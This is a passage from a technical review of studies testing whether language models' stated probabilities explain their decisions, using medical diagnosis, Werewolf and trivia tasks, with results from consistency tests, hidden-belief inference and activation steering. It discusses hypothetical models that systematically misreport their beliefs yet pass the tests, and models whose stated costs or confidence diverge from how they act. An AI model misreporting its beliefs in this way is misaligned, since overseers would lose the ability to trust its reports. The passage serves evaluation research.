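The average rises throughout, so the model passes even though it defers most often in the middle. If no values of d worked, no agent of this kind could hold the reported beliefs and make these choices.

### What the two conditions establish together

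The paper's main theorem is that both conditions hold if and only if there could be an agent that believes the reported probabilities, roughly maximizes some utility, and produces exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes as the model.

Yamin and colleagues prove that such an agent exists by constructing one. The agent believes the probability the model reports, and at each reported probability it takes each action as often as the model does. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and some C make those frequencies optimal. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions have the same relationship to the outcomes as the model's, even though the agent uses only the reported probability.

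For this class of agents, no test that uses only reports, actions and outcomes can be more demanding than this one. A stricter test would need other data, such as choices under known stakes or measurements inside the model.

The theorem allows C to be convex without being strictly convex, so the agent can be indifferent between actions and choose among them in any pattern. This can make the weak form of monotonicity, which only requires that the average not fall, very easy to pass. For example, if a model never defers, the observer can set d to 1 for deferring and 0 for both diagnoses, and the average is then 0 at every reported probability, whatever the model diagnoses. The strict form rules this out by requiring the average to rise whenever the choices change.

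### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical questions. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real records. The other two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, used probability models designed by a clinician.

Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. A prompt described a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and asked for the probability of the condition. In a separate context, the model received the same description and stated whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Answering that it could not make a decision counted as deferring.

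The sufficiency test estimates how much information the action and the outcome share once the report is known. The estimate should be zero if the report is sufficient. It was significantly above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on colic. So no agent in the class could hold the reported beliefs and act as these models did.

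To measure the size of the failures, they predicted each outcome first from the report alone and then from the report and the action together. Adding the action cut the squared prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations.

The models did better on monotonicity. It held strictly in nine of the 16 combinations and failed in one, and the results for the other six were intermediate. An earlier version of the paper compared the actions two at a time. In that comparison, GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations, and most of the other models' violations involved deferring. For the choice between "ill" and "healthy", only Llama had violations, and only on diabetes.

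### Is a 5% improvement small?

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. For the 100 invented patients, predicting 30% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.21, and using the diagnosis as well reduces it by 13%, to 0.183. Llama's average failure was therefore slightly larger than the one in the example. If the model again diagnosed 40 patients as ill and 60 as healthy, a 5% reduction would mean that about 43% of those diagnosed as ill and 22% of those diagnosed as healthy were actually ill. A doctor who had been told 30% for every patient might not consider that difference small.

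The improvement can also be small simply because the model's actions rarely vary. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same four tasks and models and found that in some settings a model almost always deferred. A model that defers for every patient passes the sufficiency test whatever it reports, because its actions contain no information.

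Recalibrating the reports doesn't fix a failure of sufficiency. If a developer relabels every 30% as 40%, the same patients are still grouped together, and the diagnoses still separate the ill from the healthy. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports, the information estimate rose in 15 of the 16 combinations, probably because their method merges nearby reports into one value, which discards some of the information in them.

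There is some reason to trust the eight clear improvements more than the 16 statistical rejections. In the earlier version of the paper, the outcome still helped to predict a model's action in 12 of 16 combinations after the researchers accounted for all the evidence in the prompt. That can't be a real effect, because the model never saw the outcome. The prediction method must have captured the influence of the evidence imperfectly, or benefited from each patient appearing five times. In the latest version, the researchers keep all five repetitions of a patient together when they divide the data for prediction, which removes the second problem from that analysis. The information estimates are the same in both versions.

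### Noise in the reports

Random variation in the reports is enough to make sufficiency fail, even if the model uses the same belief for reporting and acting. When asked the same question repeatedly, GPT-5 with high reasoning gave probabilities with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the other models' answers varied by a similar amount.

Suppose a model correctly believes that half the patients in a group each have a 20% chance of being ill and the other half each have a 40% chance, but random variation leads it to report 30% for every patient. It diagnoses illness in 20% of the first half and 60% of the second. Of the patients it diagnoses as ill, 35% are ill, compared with 27% of those it diagnoses as healthy. Sufficiency fails, even though the model's reports and diagnoses come from the same beliefs. This resembles Wolff and Folli's explanation of why people don't act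 on the beliefs they state.

Combining several answers reduces the noise. Smolin and Wilder inferred one belief from many responses and found average violations below 5%, on their own scale, for the most capable of the nine models they tested.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for Llama's results. When told it would be scored by squared error, Llama typically changed its reports by 22 percentage points, more than twice the variation between its repeated answers. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by only 7 points. Squared error rewards honest reporting, so mentioning it gives a model no reason to change its answer. Llama's report seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded, which makes it a poor guide to what Llama will do under a different prompt.

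### Consistent with its choices but not with itself

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reports were coherent with one another. Under the law of iterated expectation, the model's probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each possible value of that fact is.

For example, suppose a model thinks a patient has a 40% chance of high blood pressure, and would put the probability of diabetes at 50% with high blood pressure and 20% without it. Before learning the patient's blood pressure, it should report

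0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%.

The models' reports usually broke this rule by much more than the reports of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, and the models that did well on the tests comparing beliefs with actions did not reliably do well on this one.

A model can have one kind of consistency without the other. If the model in the example reports 45% instead of 32%, it is incoherent, but its report still explains its action if it treats the patient exactly as it treats others with a 45% chance of diabetes. A developer who wants to use reports to understand a model's decisions therefore can't rely on a coherence test such as a Dutch book, just as they couldn't rely on calibration.

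### What a model can pass without believing its reports

Passing both tests means only that the data haven't refuted the reported beliefs. A model can misreport systematically and still pass. Suppose it halves every probability before reporting it, and diagnoses illness whenever its real probability is above 50%. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so sufficiency holds, and higher reports still go with more diagnoses of illness. An observer would see the model diagnose illness whenever its reported probability is above 25%, and would naturally conclude that it weights a missed illness three times as heavily as a false alarm. In fact, it weights them equally and understates the risk.

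A single choice depends on both belief and preference, which is a familiar problem. The tests can catch a model that uses a symptom in its diagnosis but leaves it out of its report, though not one that consistently distorts the scale of its reports.

A model with two levels of belief in Smets's sense could also pass, though Yamin and colleagues don't discuss his theory. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness both for patients it has good statistics on and for patients it knows little about, but defers only for the second group. If 30% of each group are ill, whether the model defers adds no information about the outcome. Sufficiency then holds, even though the model's choices depend on how much it knows about the patients, which its reports don't show.

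Finally, testing sufficiency requires known outcomes, which we don't have for a model's reported probability of being conscious. For those reports, we can test only monotonicity, which compares the reports with the model's actions and does not require knowing the right answer.

### Estimating the costs, or supplying them

The two conditions show whether some preferences could explain a model's choices, but not which ones. In their companion study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues estimated the relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. They then counted how often the decisions matched the best action given the model's reports and these penalties. They also asked the models to state the penalties they were using.

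| Model | Match with estimated costs | Match with stated costs | Match with estimated costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 82% | 24% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 85% |

The stated costs explain the decisions poorly, so a model's reports about its preferences, like those about its beliefs, can be inaccurate. The first column has an advantage, because the researchers chose its costs to fit the decisions.

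The last column shows that models act more consistently on a probability when they can see it. But showing the probability also changed the estimated costs, as though deferring now carried a higher penalty. It therefore altered the behavior the test was meant to explain, much as asking for confidence made models defend their answers more consistently in the experiment where a user disputed them.

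A later study, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), again stated the costs in the prompt. It gave six small open models binary decisions in 20 subject areas. The costs of a false alarm and a missed event set the decision threshold, as the penalty did in RiskEval.

When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. With reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models.

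The study also measured whether introducing costs changed the models' probabilities, and it allowed for noise in doing so. The researchers compared the average of five earlier reports with one report made alongside a decision. Even if the belief never changes, these will differ by an average of about

√(2/π) × √(σ_d² + σ_r²/5),

where σ_d and σ_r are the standard deviations of the later and earlier reports. If both are 10 percentage points, this is about 9 points. The untrained models' reports shifted by considerably more than noise could explain, so they were changing their probabilities when only the stakes had changed.

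Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their own earlier probability and take the action that followed from it. When the models answered without reasoning, this training reduced contradictions for every model, including in subject areas absent from the training data. It worked less well when the stakes appeared in an unfamiliar form, such as an insurance decision for a model that had seen no similar decisions. In those cases, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. The training targets were the models' own estimates, not the true outcomes, so a model with a bad estimate learned to act on it.

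## Inferring one degree of belief from sixteen answers

When an experiment compares one report with one choice, a mismatch is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored its belief when it chose, or its report may have been a few points too high or too low. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by collecting many answers about the same case and treating them as imperfect measurements of one hidden number. They infer the number from some of the answers and check whether it predicts the rest. If it does, they think it is useful to call the number a degree of belief.

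### A hidden number behind the answers

Let z be the hidden number for one case, such as how likely a language model takes a patient to have kidney disease. It lies between 0 and 1. For each kind of yes-or-no decision, labeled j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log[P / (1 − P)] = α_j + β_j × log[z / (1 − z)],

where P is the probability that the language model acts, for example by recommending a screening test. β_j must be positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely, and a large β_j means that the choice changes sharply as z rises. α_j makes acting more or less likely at every value of z.

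For example, if β is 2 and α is log 4, the odds of acting are four times the square of the odds given by z:

| Hidden belief z | Odds given by z | Odds of acting | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/4 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 33.3% | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The inferred threshold is the value of z at which the model acts half the time. Its log-odds equal −α/β, which gives 33.3% here.

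Choices alone can't fix the scale of z, because an observer could stretch or shift the log-odds of every z, adjust α and β to compensate, and predict exactly the same choices. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the model's numerical reports vary around an average of exactly z. A hidden belief of 30% therefore means that the model would report 30% on average.

They also assume that z is the only thing connecting the answers about a case, so for an observer who knows z, one answer doesn't help predict another. This assumption resembles the sufficiency condition of Yamin and colleagues, but it concerns the model's other answers rather than the true outcome.

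### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three domains.

In the kidney-disease domain, the model read a patient profile, such as one describing a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no reported diabetes or hypertension. In the social-science domain, it read the materials of a two-condition survey experiment and judged whether the average answer would be higher in condition A. In one experiment, participants read about either rising share prices or Verizon's phone network, then rated how well blue-collar workers had done in the past year.

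The third domain was Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. The model saw everything one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In one case, the player is Alex, who knows he is the village doctor, and the model judges whether Jamie is a werewolf. Two of the six other surviving players are werewolves. Only one player has spoken, and that player accused no one, so Jamie's chance of being a werewolf is about 2/6, or 33.3%.

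For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers. Three were reports: a probability, one of five probability ranges, and one of five ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. For one decision, the prompt gave no threshold or payoffs and simply posed a choice, such as whether to vote to eliminate Jamie in the final vote of the game. The other 12 came from four decision problems, each presented in three ways. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

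They estimated the parameters separately for each model and domain and tested the predictions on about a fifth of the cases, which they had set aside. They kept only cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format. This removed few cases for most models, but it left only 63% of Llama's Werewolf cases. If Llama's answers were also less coherent in the discarded cases, its results look better than they should.

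### One decision in three framings

A threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet can all express the same problem. The table shows this for the kidney patient, using the 2:1 bet from the opening example. Here p is the probability that the patient has the disease.

| Framing | Instruction | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
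| Error costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 1 − p < 2p, so p > 1/3 |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 2p > 1 − p, so p > 1/3 |

In the middle row, 1 − p is the average loss from screening and 2p is the average loss from not screening. In the other three problems, the 2 becomes 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

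A risk-neutral agent makes the same decision in every framing, but a risk-averse one may not. Suppose an agent's utility is −1 for losing 1 point, −3 for losing 2 points, and +1.5 for winning 2 points. With error costs, it should screen when 1 − p < 3p, or when p is above 25%. With the bet, it should accept when 1.5p > 1 − p, or when p is above 40%. It uses the 33.3% threshold only when the prompt states it directly.

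### How well the number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder used the three reports to predict the 13 decisions, then used the 13 decisions to predict the three reports. They scored the predictions by concordance. For each bet, they compared every pair of patients for which the model accepted the bet on one and declined it on the other. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the predicted chance of accepting was higher for the patient whose bet the model accepted. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

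For the more capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, so their reports and decisions contain much of the same information. But concordance measures only ranking, so a model can score well while ignoring the instructed threshold. If a model accepts the 2:1 bet only when it reports a probability above 60%, its reports still predict which bets it will accept, although a risk-neutral agent would accept many more.

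Predictions also transferred to a domain or framing that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the parameters, though accuracy fell more for the weaker models than for the stronger ones. An observer can therefore predict a strong model's decisions in a new setting without first collecting many examples there.

A developer rarely has 16 answers about each case, so Smolin and Wilder also measured how much of this predictive power remains with only the stated probability. They measured predictive power by how far concordance rose above 0.5. If all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.86, the share recovered is 0.36/0.40, or 90%. The stated probability recovered over 90% for the best models but was a much poorer summary for weaker ones.

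The 90% is a share of what the hidden number can predict, which could be less than everything predictable about the model's choices. The calculation would miss the influence of a second hidden number, for example. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a version with two hidden numbers and another in which the relationship between z and each answer could curve. Neither predicted noticeably better than the original.

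These results are more favorable than those of Pal and colleagues, whose models often bet against their own forecasts. Those models saw a market price only when betting, whereas Smolin and Wilder gave the same evidence about the case in all 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder also used mostly newer models. The comparison suggests that some of the earlier mismatches came from the market price or from weaker models, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say how many.

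### Thresholds the models acted on

Because z is on the scale of reported probabilities, Smolin and Wilder could compare each inferred threshold with the instructed one. They plotted the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing and were often higher when the prompt presented the choice as a bet, an effect largely absent in Terra.

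Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher thresholds for bets, and take no position on whether those thresholds are irrational. We can test this explanation by comparing a model with the risk-averse agent above, whose threshold is higher than instructed for bets but lower than instructed for error costs. If a model's threshold is too high in both framings, aversion to risk in points is a poor explanation. A general reluctance to gamble could raise the threshold for bets alone, especially when the bet is on whether a patient is ill.

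This also helps explain how a report can be informative but misleading. A weaker model may be reliably more likely to accept a bet when it states 45% than when it states 30%, yet still turn down a bet that is worthwhile at 45%. An observer who had measured the model's betting threshold could predict the refusal, but a user who took the percentage at face value would not expect it.

Terra was the strongest model in the study, but it isn't the strongest in its family. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol the flagship and describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work. The trend across the nine models suggests that a stronger model would do at least as well, though Smolin and Wilder didn't test one.

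### Reasoning that changes the belief

A model that reasons step by step can reach different conclusions from the same evidence because it chooses its words partly at random. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder stopped a model partway through its reasoning and generated the continuation many times, a method from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each domain. The model first wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, such as how likely Jamie was to be a werewolf, without being required to give a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times from each piece of reasoning, in independent continuations. This gave 25 probabilities per case, or 750 for each model and domain.

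About half of the variation in the probabilities the model reported for a given case came from differences in the reasoning it had already written. The rest came from the model reporting different probabilities after the same reasoning.

For example, if the reports follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two reports that continue from different reasoning will differ by about 11 points on average, and two that continue from the same reasoning will differ by about 8.

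A report and a choice from separate runs may therefore express different beliefs. In one run, a model might flag something suspicious in Jamie's behavior and put the probability at 45%, while in another it might find nothing and put it at 25%. If a researcher pairs the report from the second run with the bet from the first, the model will seem to accept a 2:1 bet on an event it rates only 25% likely, even if its report and choice are consistent within each run.

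Smolin and Wilder tested this directly by having the models write 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collecting all 16 answers after each one. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, sometimes substantially better. But answers from a different run usually still had some predictive value, so part of the belief was shared across runs.

This complicates the earlier advice to ask for a probability in one conversation and offer the bet in another. Separate conversations prevent the report from influencing the choice, but the model can reason to a different belief in each one. Both Pal and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues separated reports from choices, so differences between runs may explain some of the inconsistency they found.

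Branching from shared reasoning is a good compromise because the report and the choice start from the same reasoning, but the model produces each without seeing the other. It works less well if the shared reasoning contains a percentage, because the model can then copy it into the report and apply it to the bet. A researcher could check for this by repeating the analysis without the pieces of reasoning that state a number.

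The result also bears on what holds the belief. Wilder considers three candidates in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*: the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, and the model with a whole conversation. The branching experiment suggests that an observer needs to consider both the model and the conversation, since the runs share something but differ systematically.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not all of its changing answers express what it believes.

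The separate-agents reply fits the branching results better, as long as the agents can share many of their beliefs. A wish to please the user doesn't easily explain why reports differ between runs where the user asks the same question. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. In the branching experiment, the context that changed the belief was the model's own writing.

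The study included stronger models than Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. A stronger model might reach similar conclusions by every route, which would make separate runs less of a problem.

### Does prediction make a believer?

Smolin and Wilder's approach resembles a philosophical view called interpretationism. Dennett (1981) gave a well-known version of it in *True Believers*. To predict what something will do, an observer can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs.

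Dennett doesn't think a correct prediction is enough to show that something has beliefs. He imagines treating the lectern in a lecture room as an agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that, so the beliefs add no predictive power. Wilder also thinks predictability alone isn't enough. Any behavior fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires, so the observer needs a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions should be related.

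Smolin and Wilder's hidden number passes the lectern test because it predicts answers the observer has not seen. But a simpler explanation could account for some of its success. A model might give older patients higher probabilities and also recommend screening for them, without using any estimate of risk to make the recommendation. The patient's age would then serve as the hidden number.

Two results count against this explanation. First, the parameters transferred between domains, even though a patient's age has no counterpart in Werewolf. Second, in the branching experiment, reports and decisions that followed the same reasoning still moved together when the facts of the case stayed the same, so something the model had worked out about the case was influencing both.

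Successful prediction doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs. A thermostat's temperature reading predicts both what it displays and whether it turns on the boiler, so a thermostat could pass a small version of the test. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat has a few very thin beliefs, which would become richer if it had more ways to learn about the room and more ways to act. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or a particular kind of internal state would deny that the thermostat has beliefs, and could deny that the language model does too. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

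### What the scale and the thresholds leave out

When the model's reports set the scale of z, distorted reports distort z too. The model in the previous section that halves every probability before reporting it can pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, but Smolin and Wilder's inferred thresholds could expose it. If the model compares its real probability with an instructed threshold of 33.3%, it will begin to act when its reported probability is only 16.7%, so the inferred threshold will be half the instructed one.

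Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence against this kind of distortion. This check wouldn't detect a model that wrote down the halved probability while reasoning and then compared it with the threshold. But that model would be basing its choice on the halved probability, so the report would still explain what it did.

The instructed thresholds run only from 5% to 33.3%. A model that considers an event 60% likely and one that considers it 95% likely should both act at all four thresholds, so these decisions can't distinguish them. A model that reported 95% for everything it considered more than 60% likely could still act consistently with its reports at every instructed threshold. Only the decision without a stated threshold might reveal the difference.

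This matters more in some domains than in others. Only 18% of the test patients had kidney disease, so many sensible estimates lie within the range of the thresholds. In Werewolf, the player in question was a werewolf in 48% of the test cases, and in social science, condition A had the higher average in 40% of the cases, so estimates above 33.3% should be common in both domains.

The range also excludes the thresholds above 90% at which models failed in RiskEval, usually by answering when they should have abstained. Smolin and Wilder's prompts always made acting worthwhile at fairly small probabilities, so their results don't show that Terra would hold back when acting required near-certainty. Extending the thresholds to 50%, 90% and 99% would be a simple way to test this.

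### Room for a credal state

Under Smets's theory, a model could still have a separate credal level even if one number predicts both its reports and its decisions. Smolin and Wilder don't discuss Smets, so this analysis is not from their study.

All 16 outputs call for a betting probability in Smets's sense. In three of them the model reports how likely something is, and in the other 13 it makes a decision. An agent that followed Smets would form one betting probability for the case and use it for every output, whatever its underlying beliefs, so the hidden number would be that betting probability.

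Two Werewolf players can replace the two dice in the earlier example. On the first day, Jamie has a 1/3 chance of being a werewolf because two of the six survivors other than Alex are werewolves, so belief and plausibility are both 1/3. Later, an agent might have no evidence that Quinn is a werewolf and only partial evidence that she isn't, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 2/3. Both players have a betting probability of 1/3, so nobody could tell from the 16 answers of Smets's agent that it knows less about Quinn.

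A second hidden number wouldn't help predict these answers either, even though the agent's beliefs about the two players differ. We would therefore expect a second number to add almost nothing, as was found, whether the agent has only probabilities or follows Smets.

The finding does count against a more cautious rule, under which an agent reports its betting probability but accepts a bet only if its belief exceeds the threshold. Such an agent would report 1/3 for both players, then accept a 19:1 bet on Jamie and refuse the same bet on Quinn. Adding a measure of uncommitted belief to the report would predict these choices much better than the report alone. Smolin and Wilder found little sign of this, though the kidney profiles all list the same kinds of facts, so uncommitted belief may not vary much between patients. Werewolf is a better domain for this test because players learn more as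 the game goes on.

The wording of the prompts also hides any difference between ignorance and doubt, because all three reports require a definite position on a scale. Dennett argues that people often have to state their beliefs in language more precise than the beliefs themselves, and he illustrates this with a joke about a customer who orders baked beans and has to say how many. Similarly, a model that must give a number between 0 and 1 will give one, whether or not it had so precise a degree of belief beforehand.

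Smolin and Wilder's method could still detect a richer state if some of the 16 outputs depended on how much information the model has. A researcher could offer to sell the model another round of discussion before it votes, or ask how far its probability would move if a player accused Quinn. If a second hidden number then improved the predictions, one probability would no longer adequately describe the model's belief. That number need not be uncommitted belief in Smets's sense, since a Bayesian agent would also pay more for information about a player it knew little about. As with Peter's alibi, a researcher would need new evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

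## Measurements of confidence inside the model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers alone. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also look for its confidence there and alter it to see whether the model's choices change. Two Google DeepMind studies take this approach. The first, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, is by Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues, and the second is by Kumaran alone.

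### Confidence before the model could abstain

The first study had four phases. In phase 1, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 trivia questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had four options, and the models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another prompt, they asked each model to rate its confidence in words.

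In phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in phase 1.

The researchers had good reason to measure confidence in phase 1. Once a model can abstain, it divides its probability between the answers and abstaining, so a low probability for every answer may simply reflect the decision to abstain. They confirmed this later in the study, when GPT-4o's probabilities at the moment of choice had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention. That correlation is weak evidence of consistency because those probabilities mostly reflect the decision itself.

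Confidence from phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily it could be answered from Wikipedia. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The figure was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

The quiz formula converts these implicit thresholds into penalties. A risk-neutral agent with a threshold of 77% acts as though a wrong answer loses 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 points. At 38%, it acts as though a wrong answer loses only 0.6 points. The 77% figure for GPT-4o is doubtful, because the supplement's coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. The 77% comes from a version that also accounts for difficulty, but difficulty had so little effect on GPT-4o that it shouldn't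 have moved the threshold this far.

### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in phase 3 the researchers used activation steering on Gemma. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers averaged these lists over 25 questions on which Gemma was confident and over 25 on which it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Adding a small multiple of it to Gemma's activations should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting one should lower it.

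They tested this on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence made it answer questions it would otherwise have avoided.

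This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the difference between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction partly separates questions on which Gemma was close to abstaining from those on which it was not.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the ways it could have come about. They attributed 67% of the effect to changed confidence, meaning probability moved between abstaining and the answers. They attributed another 26% to a changed decision rule, meaning Gemma abstained more or less often at the same confidence.

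The 67% figure has the same weakness as the direction. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. The measure of changed confidence includes the probability of abstaining, so it almost measures the decision itself. A cleaner test would steer Gemma with only the four answers available and check whether its confidence in its answer changed.

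### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, to answer if that probability was above a threshold T, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for help. T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

Both the threshold and the confidence from phase 1 affected how often the models abstained, but most models did not weigh them equally. If a model followed the instruction exactly, each point of confidence would offset one point of threshold. In practice, it offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

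GPT-4o was also very cautious. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, the model stops answering when the threshold reaches about 46%, whereas a model following the instructions would keep answering until it reached 80%. The corresponding figures are 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek. These comparisons measure confidence by token probability, so a model whose unstated estimate was lower would seem to follow the instructions less closely than it did.

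Gemma's behavior depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, when it should almost always abstain. The main results for Gemma use the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold, so they show what Gemma can do with a favorable prompt.

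The models in RiskEval barely responded to penalties, whereas GPT-4o clearly responded to a stated threshold. Stating the threshold may help, but Gemma's results suggest that its phrasing can keep a model from responding to it.

### The decision-truth gap

In all four models, adding verbal confidence ratings to token-probability confidence improved the prediction of abstention. However, the ratings were worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran examined both findings in the second study, in which models rated their answers before learning that they could withdraw them.

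Kumaran scored each confidence measure twice, using the same kind of concordance as Smolin and Wilder. The first score is how often an answer the model kept had higher confidence than one it withdrew. The second is how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. The decision-truth gap is the first score minus the second.

These are the scores on trivia questions for the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning:

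| Model | Rating in words: decision | Rating in words: truth | Token probabilities: decision | Token probabilities: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Across these questions and a harder set, the median gap was +0.13 for ratings in words and +0.20 for ratings from 0 to 100, but only +0.018 for token-probability confidence.

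A large gap means that the ratings predict a model's decisions much better than they predict the truth. Another measure may still predict the decisions better, as GPT-4o's token probabilities did when compared with its ratings in words.

The gap didn't depend on the prompt's advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed this advice, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the trivia questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gaps hardly changed.

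Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed the same pattern on four sets of questions. The gap for ratings in words was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. These models saw their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to keep it. A phrase such as "this must be right" could therefore have influenced both, which would fit Smolin and Wilder's finding that reports and decisions agree better when they follow the same reasoning.

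### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran considers two accounts of the ratings. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model withdraws the answer if the estimate falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

We can't decide between them from the gap alone, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large gap. Suppose such a model gives 50 answers 60% confidence and another 50 answers 80% confidence, and keeps only the second group. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, for a score of 1. Because the model is calibrated, 30 answers in the first group are right and 10 in the second are wrong. Its confidence therefore scores only 0.62 for predicting the truth, so the gap is +0.38.

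To distinguish between the two accounts, Kumaran used token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. For each model and set of questions, he fitted a straight line predicting the ratings from the token probabilities and kept the residual, the part of each rating that the line didn't explain. He argues that the residual would be measurement noise, predicting neither decisions nor truth, if the first account were right, and would predict only decisions if the second were right.

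The residual of the ratings in words had a median score of 0.64 for decisions and 0.49 for truth, where 0.5 is chance. Kumaran concludes that ratings contain a component tied to commitment.

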